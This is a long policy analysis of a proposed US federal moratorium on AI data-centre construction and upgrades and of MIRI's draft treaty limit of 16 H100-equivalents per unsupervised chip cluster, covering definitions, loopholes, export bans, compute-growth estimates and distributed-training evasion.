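The bill treats everything on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" as one data centre if the same company owns or operates it, so that developers can't split a large project into halls below 20 MW. Companies under common control count as one, so a developer can't avoid this rule by setting up a subsidiary for each hall. A landlord with many tenants also can't treat each tenant's servers as a separate facility.

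Unrelated landlords might have more success. Two could each build 15 MW on neighbouring plots and rent the buildings to the same AI developer. The buildings would probably still count together if the developer ran the servers in both, because under the bill, who operates a site matters as well as who owns it. It is less clear whether they would count together if each landlord ran its own servers and sold the developer only computing time.

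"Otherwise connected" is the vaguest part of the rule. A shared substation or private road might count as a connection. On a broad reading, the fibre-optic cables that link distant sites for distributed training might also count, and a large cloud company's data centres across the whole country could then form a single facility. Courts would more likely require the sites to be close together, because the phrase follows "contiguous" and "adjacent". Under that reading, a company could build 19 MW sites several kilometres apart without meeting the physical test, though the use test might still apply to each one.

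### Upgrading and the chips already running

From the day the bill became law, construction and upgrading of AI data centres could not "commence or proceed", so work on half-built ones would have to stop. New York's order, by contrast, lets projects continue if their applications were complete before the pause.

The ban on upgrading matters because a 20 MW site that replaced its H100s with Rubin chips would have about 2.2 times the computing power from the same electricity supply. The bill counts equipment and server racks as part of a data centre, so it would very likely forbid that replacement.

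The sponsors describe this part of the bill less strictly. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a release from her office, and *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, both refer to the "expansion" of existing data centres. Installing new chips in an old building is an upgrade, but many people wouldn't call it an expansion. The bill's text would prevail over the press releases, but the difference suggests that even supporters may not agree on how much the bill forbids.

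The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. Replacing a failed chip with an identical one looks like repair, but it is less clear what an operator should do when the old model is no longer sold. The bill also makes no exception for improvements that help the neighbours, so an operator might have to wait for Congress before installing quieter fans or a cooling system that uses less water. An exception for work that adds no computing power would solve this with little harm to the bill's aims.

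The bill doesn't restrict the use of chips already running. Their owners could keep training new models and serving existing ones. They could also install better software, since the definition covers only physical things.

### The conditions for ending the halt

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to expressly end the halt.

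Some of the conditions concern AI itself. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release, and policies would have to prevent job losses from AI and share the companies' wealth with the public. Others apply to data centres built or upgraded afterwards, which could not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs, and affected communities would have the power to reject them. The bill would separately ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

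Several conditions would be nearly impossible to satisfy if enforced strictly. For example, no law can guarantee that a large new electricity user never raises anyone's bill. In practice Congress would judge whether it had met the conditions, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium even if they hadn't been met, so they are best read as an agenda for negotiation. The bill's real force comes from its default, which keeps construction frozen until both chambers and the president agree on new legislation or Congress overrides a veto.

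The best argument for such an open-ended halt is that it gives AI companies a strong reason to accept regulation. But the bill combines largely unrelated purposes. If Congress created a strict approval system for dangerous AI but remained divided over union labour, the halt would continue even though its main safety condition had been met.

### Inspections without penalties

The Secretary of Energy would publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre, including its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and sources of finance. The report would not have to include the number or type of AI chips, the power of each rack or the share of work that is AI. Data on energy use would help officials apply the 20 MW threshold, but they would have to gather most of the other facts in the definition separately.

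The Secretary could do so with subpoenas, written questions and inspections. The physical test would be fairly easy to check, since an inspector can read the electrical plans and look for coolant pipes. Checking the use test would require contracts, computer logs or customer records.

Each report would also have to include a certification that the data centre has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing sites have received tax breaks, so their reports could not truthfully include it, and the bill doesn't provide for that case.

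It also sets no fines or other penalties for building illegally. The Secretary could make future permits conditional on compliance, but state and local bodies issue most of the permits a data centre needs. The government would presumably have to ask a court to stop a project that broke the law. By contrast, the federal reporting bill provides for a penalty once a report is six months late, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

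### The bill's standing in Congress

Sanders introduced S. 4214 on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 9442 on 24 June. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists 14 cosponsors, all Democrats, and referrals to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs. PolicySoup's tracker page *S. 4214 (119th)* (2026) showed no hearings or amendments for the Senate bill as of August. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House energy committee was preparing to vote on other data-centre legislation in July, but that a moratorium was "not on the table".

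The November elections improved the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the next Congress. By November the House bill had 20 cosponsors, according to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile opinion piece. On 17 November several current and incoming House members gathered outside the Capitol to call for the moratorium. They included Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that sets the terms of House debates, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026).

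The idea has some Republican support too. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri urged his party to back a moratorium on data centres before it loses its majority. Unlike the bill, his call did not distinguish AI data centres from others.

The bill still looks unlikely to pass while Donald Trump is president, because his administration wants more data centres built. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him. With every member voting, that means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to end debate.

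Measures on costs have much broader support. The House voted 417 to 3 in September for a bill that would have state regulators consider making data centres above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need, but Senate Democrats then blocked it. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio is planning a single large bill on electricity costs, water and secrecy agreements (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*), though neither proposal would halt construction.

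The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would have to reintroduce theirs and could then define "at scale" and "upgrading".

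## Whether a halt on construction slows frontier AI

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to slow AI, but their bill restricts buildings and equipment, not the training of models. A construction halt slows frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, only if five premises hold:

1. Frontier AI needs more compute to keep improving.
2. The extra compute would come from new sites in the area the halt covers.
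3. Developers can't make up the loss by moving chips from inference to training, renting other companies' chips or replacing old chips with faster ones.
4. Construction doesn't move elsewhere.
5. The halt lasts long enough to matter.

Most of these premises are weak for the state pauses. They are stronger for the federal bill, because it would also stop half-built sites, upgrades and many exports.

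### How much progress depends on new compute

Leading developers' purchases suggest that they need more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 figure.

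A better model doesn't always need a bigger training run. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run, which produced the released model, than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for all research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion. Total R&D compute is therefore a better guide to how much compute a developer needs than the size of its largest run.

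Developers also keep finding methods that get more out of the same chips. A halt could therefore slow progress without stopping it, even if developers got no more chips.

### Where developers' compute goes

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

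OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI. When this is added to the roughly $5 billion it spent on R&D compute, final training runs make up about 7% of the total. Inference has since grown, and by 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users.

These proportions leave a lot of room for larger training runs. At the 2024 shares, OpenAI could have tripled its spending on final runs by taking another 14% of its total compute from experiments and from serving users. Switching chips to training is also easier than it used to be, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating outputs, which chips that serve users already do.

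Existing sites are large enough for such runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites with more than 800 MW of IT power each. The largest, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1,037 MW and had around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If Anthropic could use all of those for one run at 40% utilisation, the run would reach 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, about 45 times the training compute of Llama 3 405B.

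Developers could therefore still carry out a record training run in the first year of a construction halt, but they would have to choose between larger runs, more experiments and more users. Cutting experiments would slow progress later, because researchers use them to find the methods for the next model.

### What developers can do without new buildings

Frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI chips. The five with the most compute are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's median estimates for them add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million were operating worldwide, depending on how long buyers took to install new chips, so the five had 38 to 51% of the total. Much of the rest serves cloud customers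 or runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

Developers can get some of these chips by outbidding the current users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site that xAI had built for itself, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding any to the world's total.

Developers could also add computing power during a halt by replacing old chips. OpenAI had about 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025, while NVIDIA's figures for its Rubin generation imply 1,600. A developer with a fleet like OpenAI's could get about 1.7 times as much computing power from the same electricity, if its buildings could cool the new chips.

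The table converts each response into months of growth. It assumes that compute would otherwise quadruple every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

| Response to a halt | Gain in R&D compute | Growth it replaces | State pauses | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut inference from half of compute to a quarter | 1.5 times | 3.5 months | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rent half the AI chips the five developers don't use | 1.8 times | 5 months | Allowed | Allowed |
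| Replace the whole fleet with Rubin chips | 1.7 times | 5 months | Mostly allowed | Forbidden |

Multiplied together, the gains from the responses that the federal bill allows come to 2.7 times, equivalent to almost nine months of growth. Adding new chips, which the state pauses generally permit, raises the total to 4.7 times, or a little over 13 months.

These estimates are generous, because a developer that halved the compute for its users would lose revenue, and many of the other chips are tied up in long contracts. The estimate for renting also uses the higher figure for the world's total. Each response also works only once. A short halt would therefore have little effect on frontier research, although customers and smaller AI companies would pay higher prices. By May 2026, the hourly price of an AI chip had already risen by about 30% since the start of the year, as Anthropic and OpenAI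 competed for supply.

### Moving to other states and countries

Developers can often avoid a state pause by building in another state. According to Goldman Sachs, they frequently apply in several regions at once and proceed only with the most favourable site, so many already have an alternative. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) finds that states with no statewide pause or change of regulator hold about half of the capacity Rystad expects that is not yet under construction. Virginia, Pennsylvania, Arizona and Indiana lead that group.

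Some developers would find moving harder. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* reports that all of OpenAI's planned data centres are in states whose new governors backed a pause during their campaigns. But OpenAI rents most of its compute, so it could also lease space at sites that other companies are building elsewhere.

A national halt in the United States would leave developers with only foreign sites, and other countries couldn't quickly replace the lost capacity. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, forecasts about 50 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the firm's US forecast at 38 GW. If both figures count capacity in the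 same way, the rest of the world would have to build about four times as much as forecast to replace the US share.

Relocation becomes much more plausible over several years. Other governments could offer land and power, and American developers could use the new sites over the internet. Google announced a planned $15 billion investment in Malaysia in the week of the November elections, though Cleanview calls the timing a coincidence. SpaceX is developing data centres in space, though nobody has yet built one that could replace a campus on the ground. The bill would arguably not cover them, because its definition covers "stationary items" on a site.

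### The export ban

The bill's sponsors address relocation in section 4. From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale. The ban would apply to countries without laws "comparable" to those that Congress must pass before the domestic halt can end. The U.S. Senate text defines the hardware as semiconductors, integrated circuits and any product containing them, so the ban would also cover networking and storage equipment.

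It applies to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country. A Malaysian firm that imported servers for a bank, for example, could not lawfully pass them on to a large AI developer.

The ban would be extremely broad at first, because probably no country has laws that meet all of the bill's conditions for ending the domestic halt. The United States wouldn't have them either when the ban began. Even close allies would lose access to American AI hardware.

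If officials fully enforced the ban, the bill would come close to halting AI chip sales. NVIDIA couldn't lawfully sell chips for new or upgraded AI data centres at home or send them to AI data centres abroad. This would slow AI far more than the construction halt alone, because the world's supply of AI chips would grow much more slowly.

The ban still has several gaps:

- **End use.** Identical chips can go to an AI developer or to a company below the "at scale" line, so officials would have to rely on what buyers declare unless they could inspect the sites.
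- **Remote use.** The ban covers shipments of hardware. An American developer could still rent chips that were already in a foreign data centre.
- **Foreign production.** Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan and can reach a third country without ever entering the United States. Existing American rules cover many of these because they depend on American technology, but the bill doesn't spell out how far its own ban extends.
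- **Chinese chips.** Huawei makes AI chips that American law can't keep off the Chinese market.
- **The meaning of "comparable".** The bill leaves this undefined, so an administration that favoured exports could accept a weak foreign law.

Section 4 also has no end date. Congress could lift the domestic halt while the export ban stayed in force against every country that hadn't passed similar laws. That would press other governments to regulate AI, but it would also give them a strong reason to buy chips from American companies' competitors.

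### How long a halt would have to last

A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once its developer has the permits, according to Goldman Sachs. A pause on permits in 2027 would therefore mainly affect sites due to open in 2028 and 2029. Barkin and colleagues find that about three quarters of the 33.8 GW of capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027 is already under construction. They forecast another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, and work on most of that hasn't started.

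The federal bill would work faster because it would also stop projects under way. If it had been in force at the start of 2027, it could have halted any sites that met its definition of an AI data centre among the roughly 25 GW already under construction in those states. Most state and local pauses would not stop such projects.

Cleanview counts 158.6 GW of planned data centre capacity, 41% of the US total, in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting to Hit Pause* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) gives nearly the same share. Both figures count announced capacity, so they can overstate how much a pause would delay. They may include projects that would never have been built or that already have permits, and a pause wouldn't delay either kind.

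Rystad Energy, which allows for both, arrives at a far smaller effect. It expects developers to complete only 121 GW of the 300 GW announced for 2027 to 2030, and finds that only 16% of the expected capacity still needs approval. Texas's environmental regulator resumed reviewing permits on 17 November, two weeks after Abbott's defeat, although ERCOT kept its hold on new grid connections. Rystad Energy then considers a new Texas pause that starts when Hinojosa takes office and lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027:

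| Scenario | Capacity delayed by three months or more |
|---|---|
| No new Texas pause | About 1 GW |
| Texas pause until September 2027 | About 3 GW |
| The same, with agencies slow to issue permits afterwards | About 7 GW |
| Pauses continue for another year | Over 10 GW |

In the longest case, the country would have about 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a loss of 4%. Most of the delayed sites would open by the end of 2030. Ordinary construction delays matter more, since they already push nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year.

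Local halts have had even less effect so far. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoriums and New York's pause against individual projects, and found three projects, totalling 2.3 GW, likely to face delay. Many moratoriums did not cover the project's land, applied to a permit the developer already had, or would expire before the developer needed one. The audit left out the Texas permit pause, which was by far the most serious at the time.

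Some investment analysts expect a larger effect. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* quotes Gordon Johnson, who runs the advisory firm GLJ Research, estimating that Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 GW in Texas. That is close to Rystad Energy's longest case, so the disagreement may be mostly about how long the pauses will last. Rystad's method is easier to check because the firm states its assumptions about permits, construction and speculative projects separately.

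A national halt could have a much larger effect if it lasted. Suppose the bill took effect and held for two years, with no extra construction abroad. At growth of three to four times a year, a leading developer would otherwise have had 9 to 16 times as much compute by the end. Under the halt, cutting inference and renting other companies' chips would give it 2.7 times as much for R&D, or about a sixth to a third of the trend.

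The shortfall would be smaller if growth were about to slow anyway. Epoch AI thinks growth may slow within a few years, once the leading developers have taken over most existing chips and can expand only as fast as the whole industry. But a halt that began then would have more effect, because developers would have fewer chips left to rent.

### The dispute over construction halts as AI policy

Supporters of a construction halt have a good practical reason to start with buildings, which are visible and need permits. To limit training, a government would first have to find out what developers were doing on their chips. But officials can use permits only to stop growth, and developers will train the next models in data centres that are already built.

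Another argument is that lawmakers need time. Sen. Bernie Sanders says in a release from his office that Congress is "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, makes a similar case about local effects. In a Prism article republished by The Real News Network, he says that stronger moratoriums last longer and require detailed studies that nobody should rush.

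A pause gains time to deal with local effects as soon as it stops a project, but a federal halt might not seriously constrain the leading frontier AI developers' research for much of its first nine months. Congress would gain useful time to address frontier AI only if the halt outlasted that period, and a state pause of a few months would gain almost none.

Supporters also value a halt as leverage over AI companies, and the public would probably help them get one. CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June in which only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction and 14% would support an AI data centre in their own community. People worried about AI could never pass a halt alone, but those who worry about their electricity bills could help them pass it.

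The members of this alliance want different things, and some are easier to satisfy than others. Barkin and colleagues note that a developer can pay for a grid upgrade, change its cooling or negotiate an agreement with the community, and then go ahead. Once companies offer cheaper power and quieter sites, many opponents could drop out before anyone has agreed on a rule for dangerous models. The federal bill guards against this by requiring approval of AI products before the halt can end, but the state pauses have no such requirement.

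Critics argue that a halt distracts from direct regulation. Turner Lee and West make this objection in the title of *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, written for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The objection is strong for the period of the halt itself, because the bill would not require anyone to test new models during that time. A developer could therefore train a dangerous system in an existing data centre and release it lawfully.

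Supporters can answer that the bill is meant to force Congress to create such oversight. But if Congress had the votes for a national moratorium, it could include the testing requirement in the same law. The halt could then pressure companies while regulators were already checking their models.

S&P Global (2026) is more dismissive and says the bill's wide scope and vague plan "suggest theatrics". The plan is vague, particularly about the conditions for ending the halt. The bill's poor prospects are a weaker criticism, because a bill can shape later legislation without passing, and several governors have since promised pauses of their own.

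A halt could also strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain. The largest AI developers can afford to outbid universities and small firms for the remaining chips, so a halt might slow their rivals first. Supporters who care only about the most advanced models might accept that, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who also worries about concentrated power.

Progress might also speed up again after the halt. Rystad Energy expects developers to build the delayed projects eventually, and a long national halt could leave many half-finished sites ready to resume at once. If chip makers had kept producing during the halt, developers could quickly fill those sites with better hardware. Projects that hadn't started would still take 18 to 24 months, so the recovery would be gradual unless developers had prepared for it.

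The hardest objection to answer is that if American developers slow down and foreign ones don't, the most dangerous model may come from another country. Followers can also catch up cheaply, because they can copy methods that the leaders found through expensive experiments. Denain and Wu think such copying could explain why MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs, though they call the evidence inconclusive. The export ban would help, but American law can't stop China from building with its own chips.

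The bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in support. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. A national construction halt doesn't meet either condition.

The AI safety researchers cited in the bill ask for limits on AI development. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A 2023 open letter asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Both proposals would restrict what developers do with chips they already own, and neither would require a halt on construction.

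A government that adopted MIRI's draft treaty might need to build new data centres to hold the chips it would gather for monitoring.

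## Limits on clusters of AI chips

MIRI's draft agreement restricts chips instead of new buildings. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s, or other chips with the same capacity, without supervision. Owners of more would have to register their chips and keep them at a monitored site. A limit like this needs a way to measure a group of chips and a rule for which chips belong to the same group.

### Ways to measure a group of chips

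The simplest method is to count the chips, which an inspector can do by looking in the racks. But a fixed number allows more computing power as chips improve. If a law had limited everyone to 16 chips when the H100 was new, it would now allow four times the computing power. Sixteen H100s perform about 15,800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while 16 of NVIDIA's current Rubin chips perform about 64,000 trillion. The time needed for a training run of 10^24 FLOP would fall from five years to 15 months.

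A limit that only counts chips is also too strict on weak ones. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a limit of 16 chips would apply equally to a room of gaming PCs and to two AI servers.

A limit on total FLOP/s accounts for faster chips, and H100-equivalents express the same measure in a more convenient unit. But both depend on the precision of the numbers being processed. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A limit of 16,000 trillion operations a second would therefore allow 16 H100s if the limit applied to 16-bit operations, but eight if it applied to 8-bit operations.

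Total Processing Performance (TPP) was designed to deal with this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H100 scores almost the same at 16 bits (989 × 16 = 15,824) as at 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). MIRI defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s or a TPP of 15,824.

For newer chips, those two definitions can give very different answers. NVIDIA's figures imply that a Rubin chip performs about 4,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is then 64,000 at 16 bits, equivalent to four H100s, or 140,000 at 8 bits, equivalent to almost nine. The draft doesn't specify which format to use, so it is unclear whether an owner could keep about four Rubin chips without supervision, as the 16-bit figure would allow, or only one, as the 8-bit figure would.

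Memory and network speed help determine whether a group of chips could train a large model, though neither measures how much computation the chips can do. Memory determines how large a model they can hold, and network speed determines how quickly they can share work.

### MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents

MIRI's term for a group of chips above the limit is a "covered chip cluster". Chips belong to the same cluster if they meet any one of three conditions:

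- They are in the same place.
- The network links between their servers have a combined capacity of more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s).
- They work together on a task over a network, at any distance.

One rack from Meta's Llama 3 cluster holds 16 H100s, exactly the limit. Adding a third eight-chip server anywhere in the same building would make all 24 chips a covered cluster. MIRI's other examples of covered clusters include a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips, a single NVIDIA rack of 72 Blackwell chips and every supercomputer.

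Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and gather them into monitored sites. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move to shared sites, and their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work.

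The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for small clusters. MIRI's own timetable allows two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

The figure of 16 follows from the draft's limits on training, which require monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and ban new training runs above 10^24. MIRI assumes that the owner trains with 8-bit numbers and gets half of the chips' peak speed:

- 16 H100s × 1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s
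- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 7.3 days
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s ≈ 2 years

With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the last figure would be five years. MIRI's assumptions are more cautious, which makes sense for a limit meant to prevent a banned run.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
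| 64 | 44 hours | 6 months |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

An owner could still exceed the training limit by running 16 H100s for two years. MIRI calls this "somewhat impractical" and relies on the long wait to deter owners from trying.

The delay also depends on how the draft counts newer chips. If it counts four Rubin chips as 16 H100-equivalents, those four chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 11 months under MIRI's assumptions. Using each chip's highest TPP would restore most of the delay, because an unsupervised owner could then have only one Rubin chip, which would need more than three and a half years to reach the same total.

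### The American reporting line

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations a second, about 6,300 times MIRI's limit. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to implement it in September 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The proposed rule would have required companies to file quarterly reports covering their plans for the next six months and to answer follow-up questions from BIS, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Owners wouldn't have had to move their chips or ask permission to use them. According to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the rule was meant to help the Commerce Department assess "defense-relevant capabilities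 at the frontier" of AI.

For that purpose, officials needed to hear only from the owners of the largest clusters. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The rule would also have made developers report any run above that size. The American threshold therefore identified clusters that could train a frontier model quickly, while MIRI's limit exempts only clusters that would take years to complete a banned run.

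Neither threshold would work well for the other's purpose. A treaty that exempted clusters of up to 10^20 operations a second would let their owners perform 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, under MIRI's assumptions. If BIS had used MIRI's limit, it would have had to read reports from university departments and small companies containing little information about the frontier.

The American threshold was also unclear about numerical precision. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* quotes the proposed clause, which measured capacity for AI training "without sparsity" but didn't specify a number format. A company that trained at 8 bits might have reached the threshold with only 51,000 H100s.

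BIS also had to choose a network speed. Less than a year after the order set this at 100 Gbit/s, BIS proposed raising it to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024). A treaty meant to last decades would therefore probably need to revise its own figure many times.

### Small clusters linked over ordinary networks

Distributed training makes it harder to define a cluster. The executive order counted only machines in a single data centre, so a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring towns could have trained one model across both sites without either cluster reaching the threshold at 16-bit precision. The company might still have had to report the training run.

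The BIS proposal was broader, at least as written. The clause that Steptoe quotes covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking", so two machines count together if a chain of other machines links them. The clause doesn't include the single-site condition, but it leaves unclear whether a long-distance cable between two sites counts as data-centre networking.

MIRI's definition has no such legal gap, because it includes all chips that work together over a network. But proving that they do is difficult. Each small cluster may look lawful on its own, and an inspector who visits only one can't easily tell whether it belongs to a larger group.

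The draft originally relied on network speed to limit this risk. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Developers usually need much faster links to train large models, so MIRI expected slow connections to make distributed training impractical. Slow connections become less of an obstacle as researchers find training methods that exchange data less often.

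MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposed in April that a cluster also be covered if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 GB each. An inspector can look up a chip's memory in its specifications without having to prove what else the chip is connected to.

Memory matters because the chips have to store the model while they train it. Standard methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 GB can hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, and fewer once the chips' working data is included. Llama 3 405B would need about five times as much memory.

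A limit on computing speed doesn't control memory, because chip makers can increase one without the other. The table applies both limits to four chips, using 16-bit speeds and the makers' specifications.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips allowed by speed | Chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 GB | 17 | 40 |
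| NVIDIA Rubin | 288 GB | About 4 | 4 |

The stricter limit applies in each case. The H200 shows why MIRI changed the definition. The old one allowed 16 H200s, with 2,256 GB of memory in total, while the new one allows only nine.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of evading the limit through distributed training and require five times as many separate sites, which would make the operation easier to detect. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, and MIRI published only a summary in April. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The revised definition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a group of clusters that each stay below both limits could still look lawful.

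### The burden on ordinary chip users

A person with one gaming PC is far below the limit. MIRI estimates that 3 to 10 gaming PCs are equivalent to one H100, so it would take roughly 50 to 160 of them to exceed the limit. But the draft's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors and may extend to other hardware that people can repurpose for AI. Chips in the same place count together even if they have different owners and are not connected. Read literally, the limit could therefore apply to a student residence with 160 gaming PCs or a shop with a large stock of graphics cards.

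The memory limit could lower that number, because 41 of the most powerful gaming cards, with 32 GB each, would exceed 1,280 GB. The definition refers to "accelerator memory", which could include the memory on these cards, but MIRI's explanation of the change refers to "high-bandwidth memory", a type that gaming cards don't use.

MIRI leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex, which could exempt consumer graphics cards. A complete exemption would be risky, because anyone who bought enough of these cards could train AI with them. A better exemption would cover cards that people use separately in their own computers, but not large numbers of cards that one owner runs together.

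The rules on sales need a similar exception. Under the draft, governments would have to give two weeks' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips" and wait for approval. That could apply to someone selling a used graphics card. In its commentary, MIRI is less strict and expects governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent.

The limit would affect universities much more than gamers. MIRI says a well-funded university lab might have a cluster of about 16 H100s. One such lab could stay just within the limit, but two in the same building would together exceed it. A shared university cluster of 100 H100s would probably have to move to a monitored site. Researchers could still use it over the internet, and MIRI argues that this is not an excessive burden because cloud customers already work that way.

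That comparison is fair for a researcher who submits a job and collects the results later, but weaker for a team that needs access to the machines to test new networking equipment, or for a factory whose cameras need an answer within milliseconds. A hospital group with 50 H100s for reading scans would also have to send patient data to a site that foreign inspectors can enter. MIRI says inspectors should see only what they need, but the draft leaves the methods to be decided later.

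Owners would also face smaller burdens. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had supervised its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. Owners would have to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, although many data centres now hold both. MIRI accepts that separating the two may cause more trouble than it saves.

Governments could offset some of these costs by buying the chips or subsidising electricity at the monitored sites. MIRI suggests that the US government use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use if it pays compensation. Payment would help a company that owns spare chips more than a laboratory that has to redesign its experiments.

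### Whether 16 is too low

Critics argue that the limit could be higher, because today's largest training runs haven't caused a catastrophe and 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to complete one. This estimate assumes a run of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, at 16 bits and 50% utilisation. Even if better methods cut the compute required to a tenth, a cluster of about 64 H100s would need 50 years.

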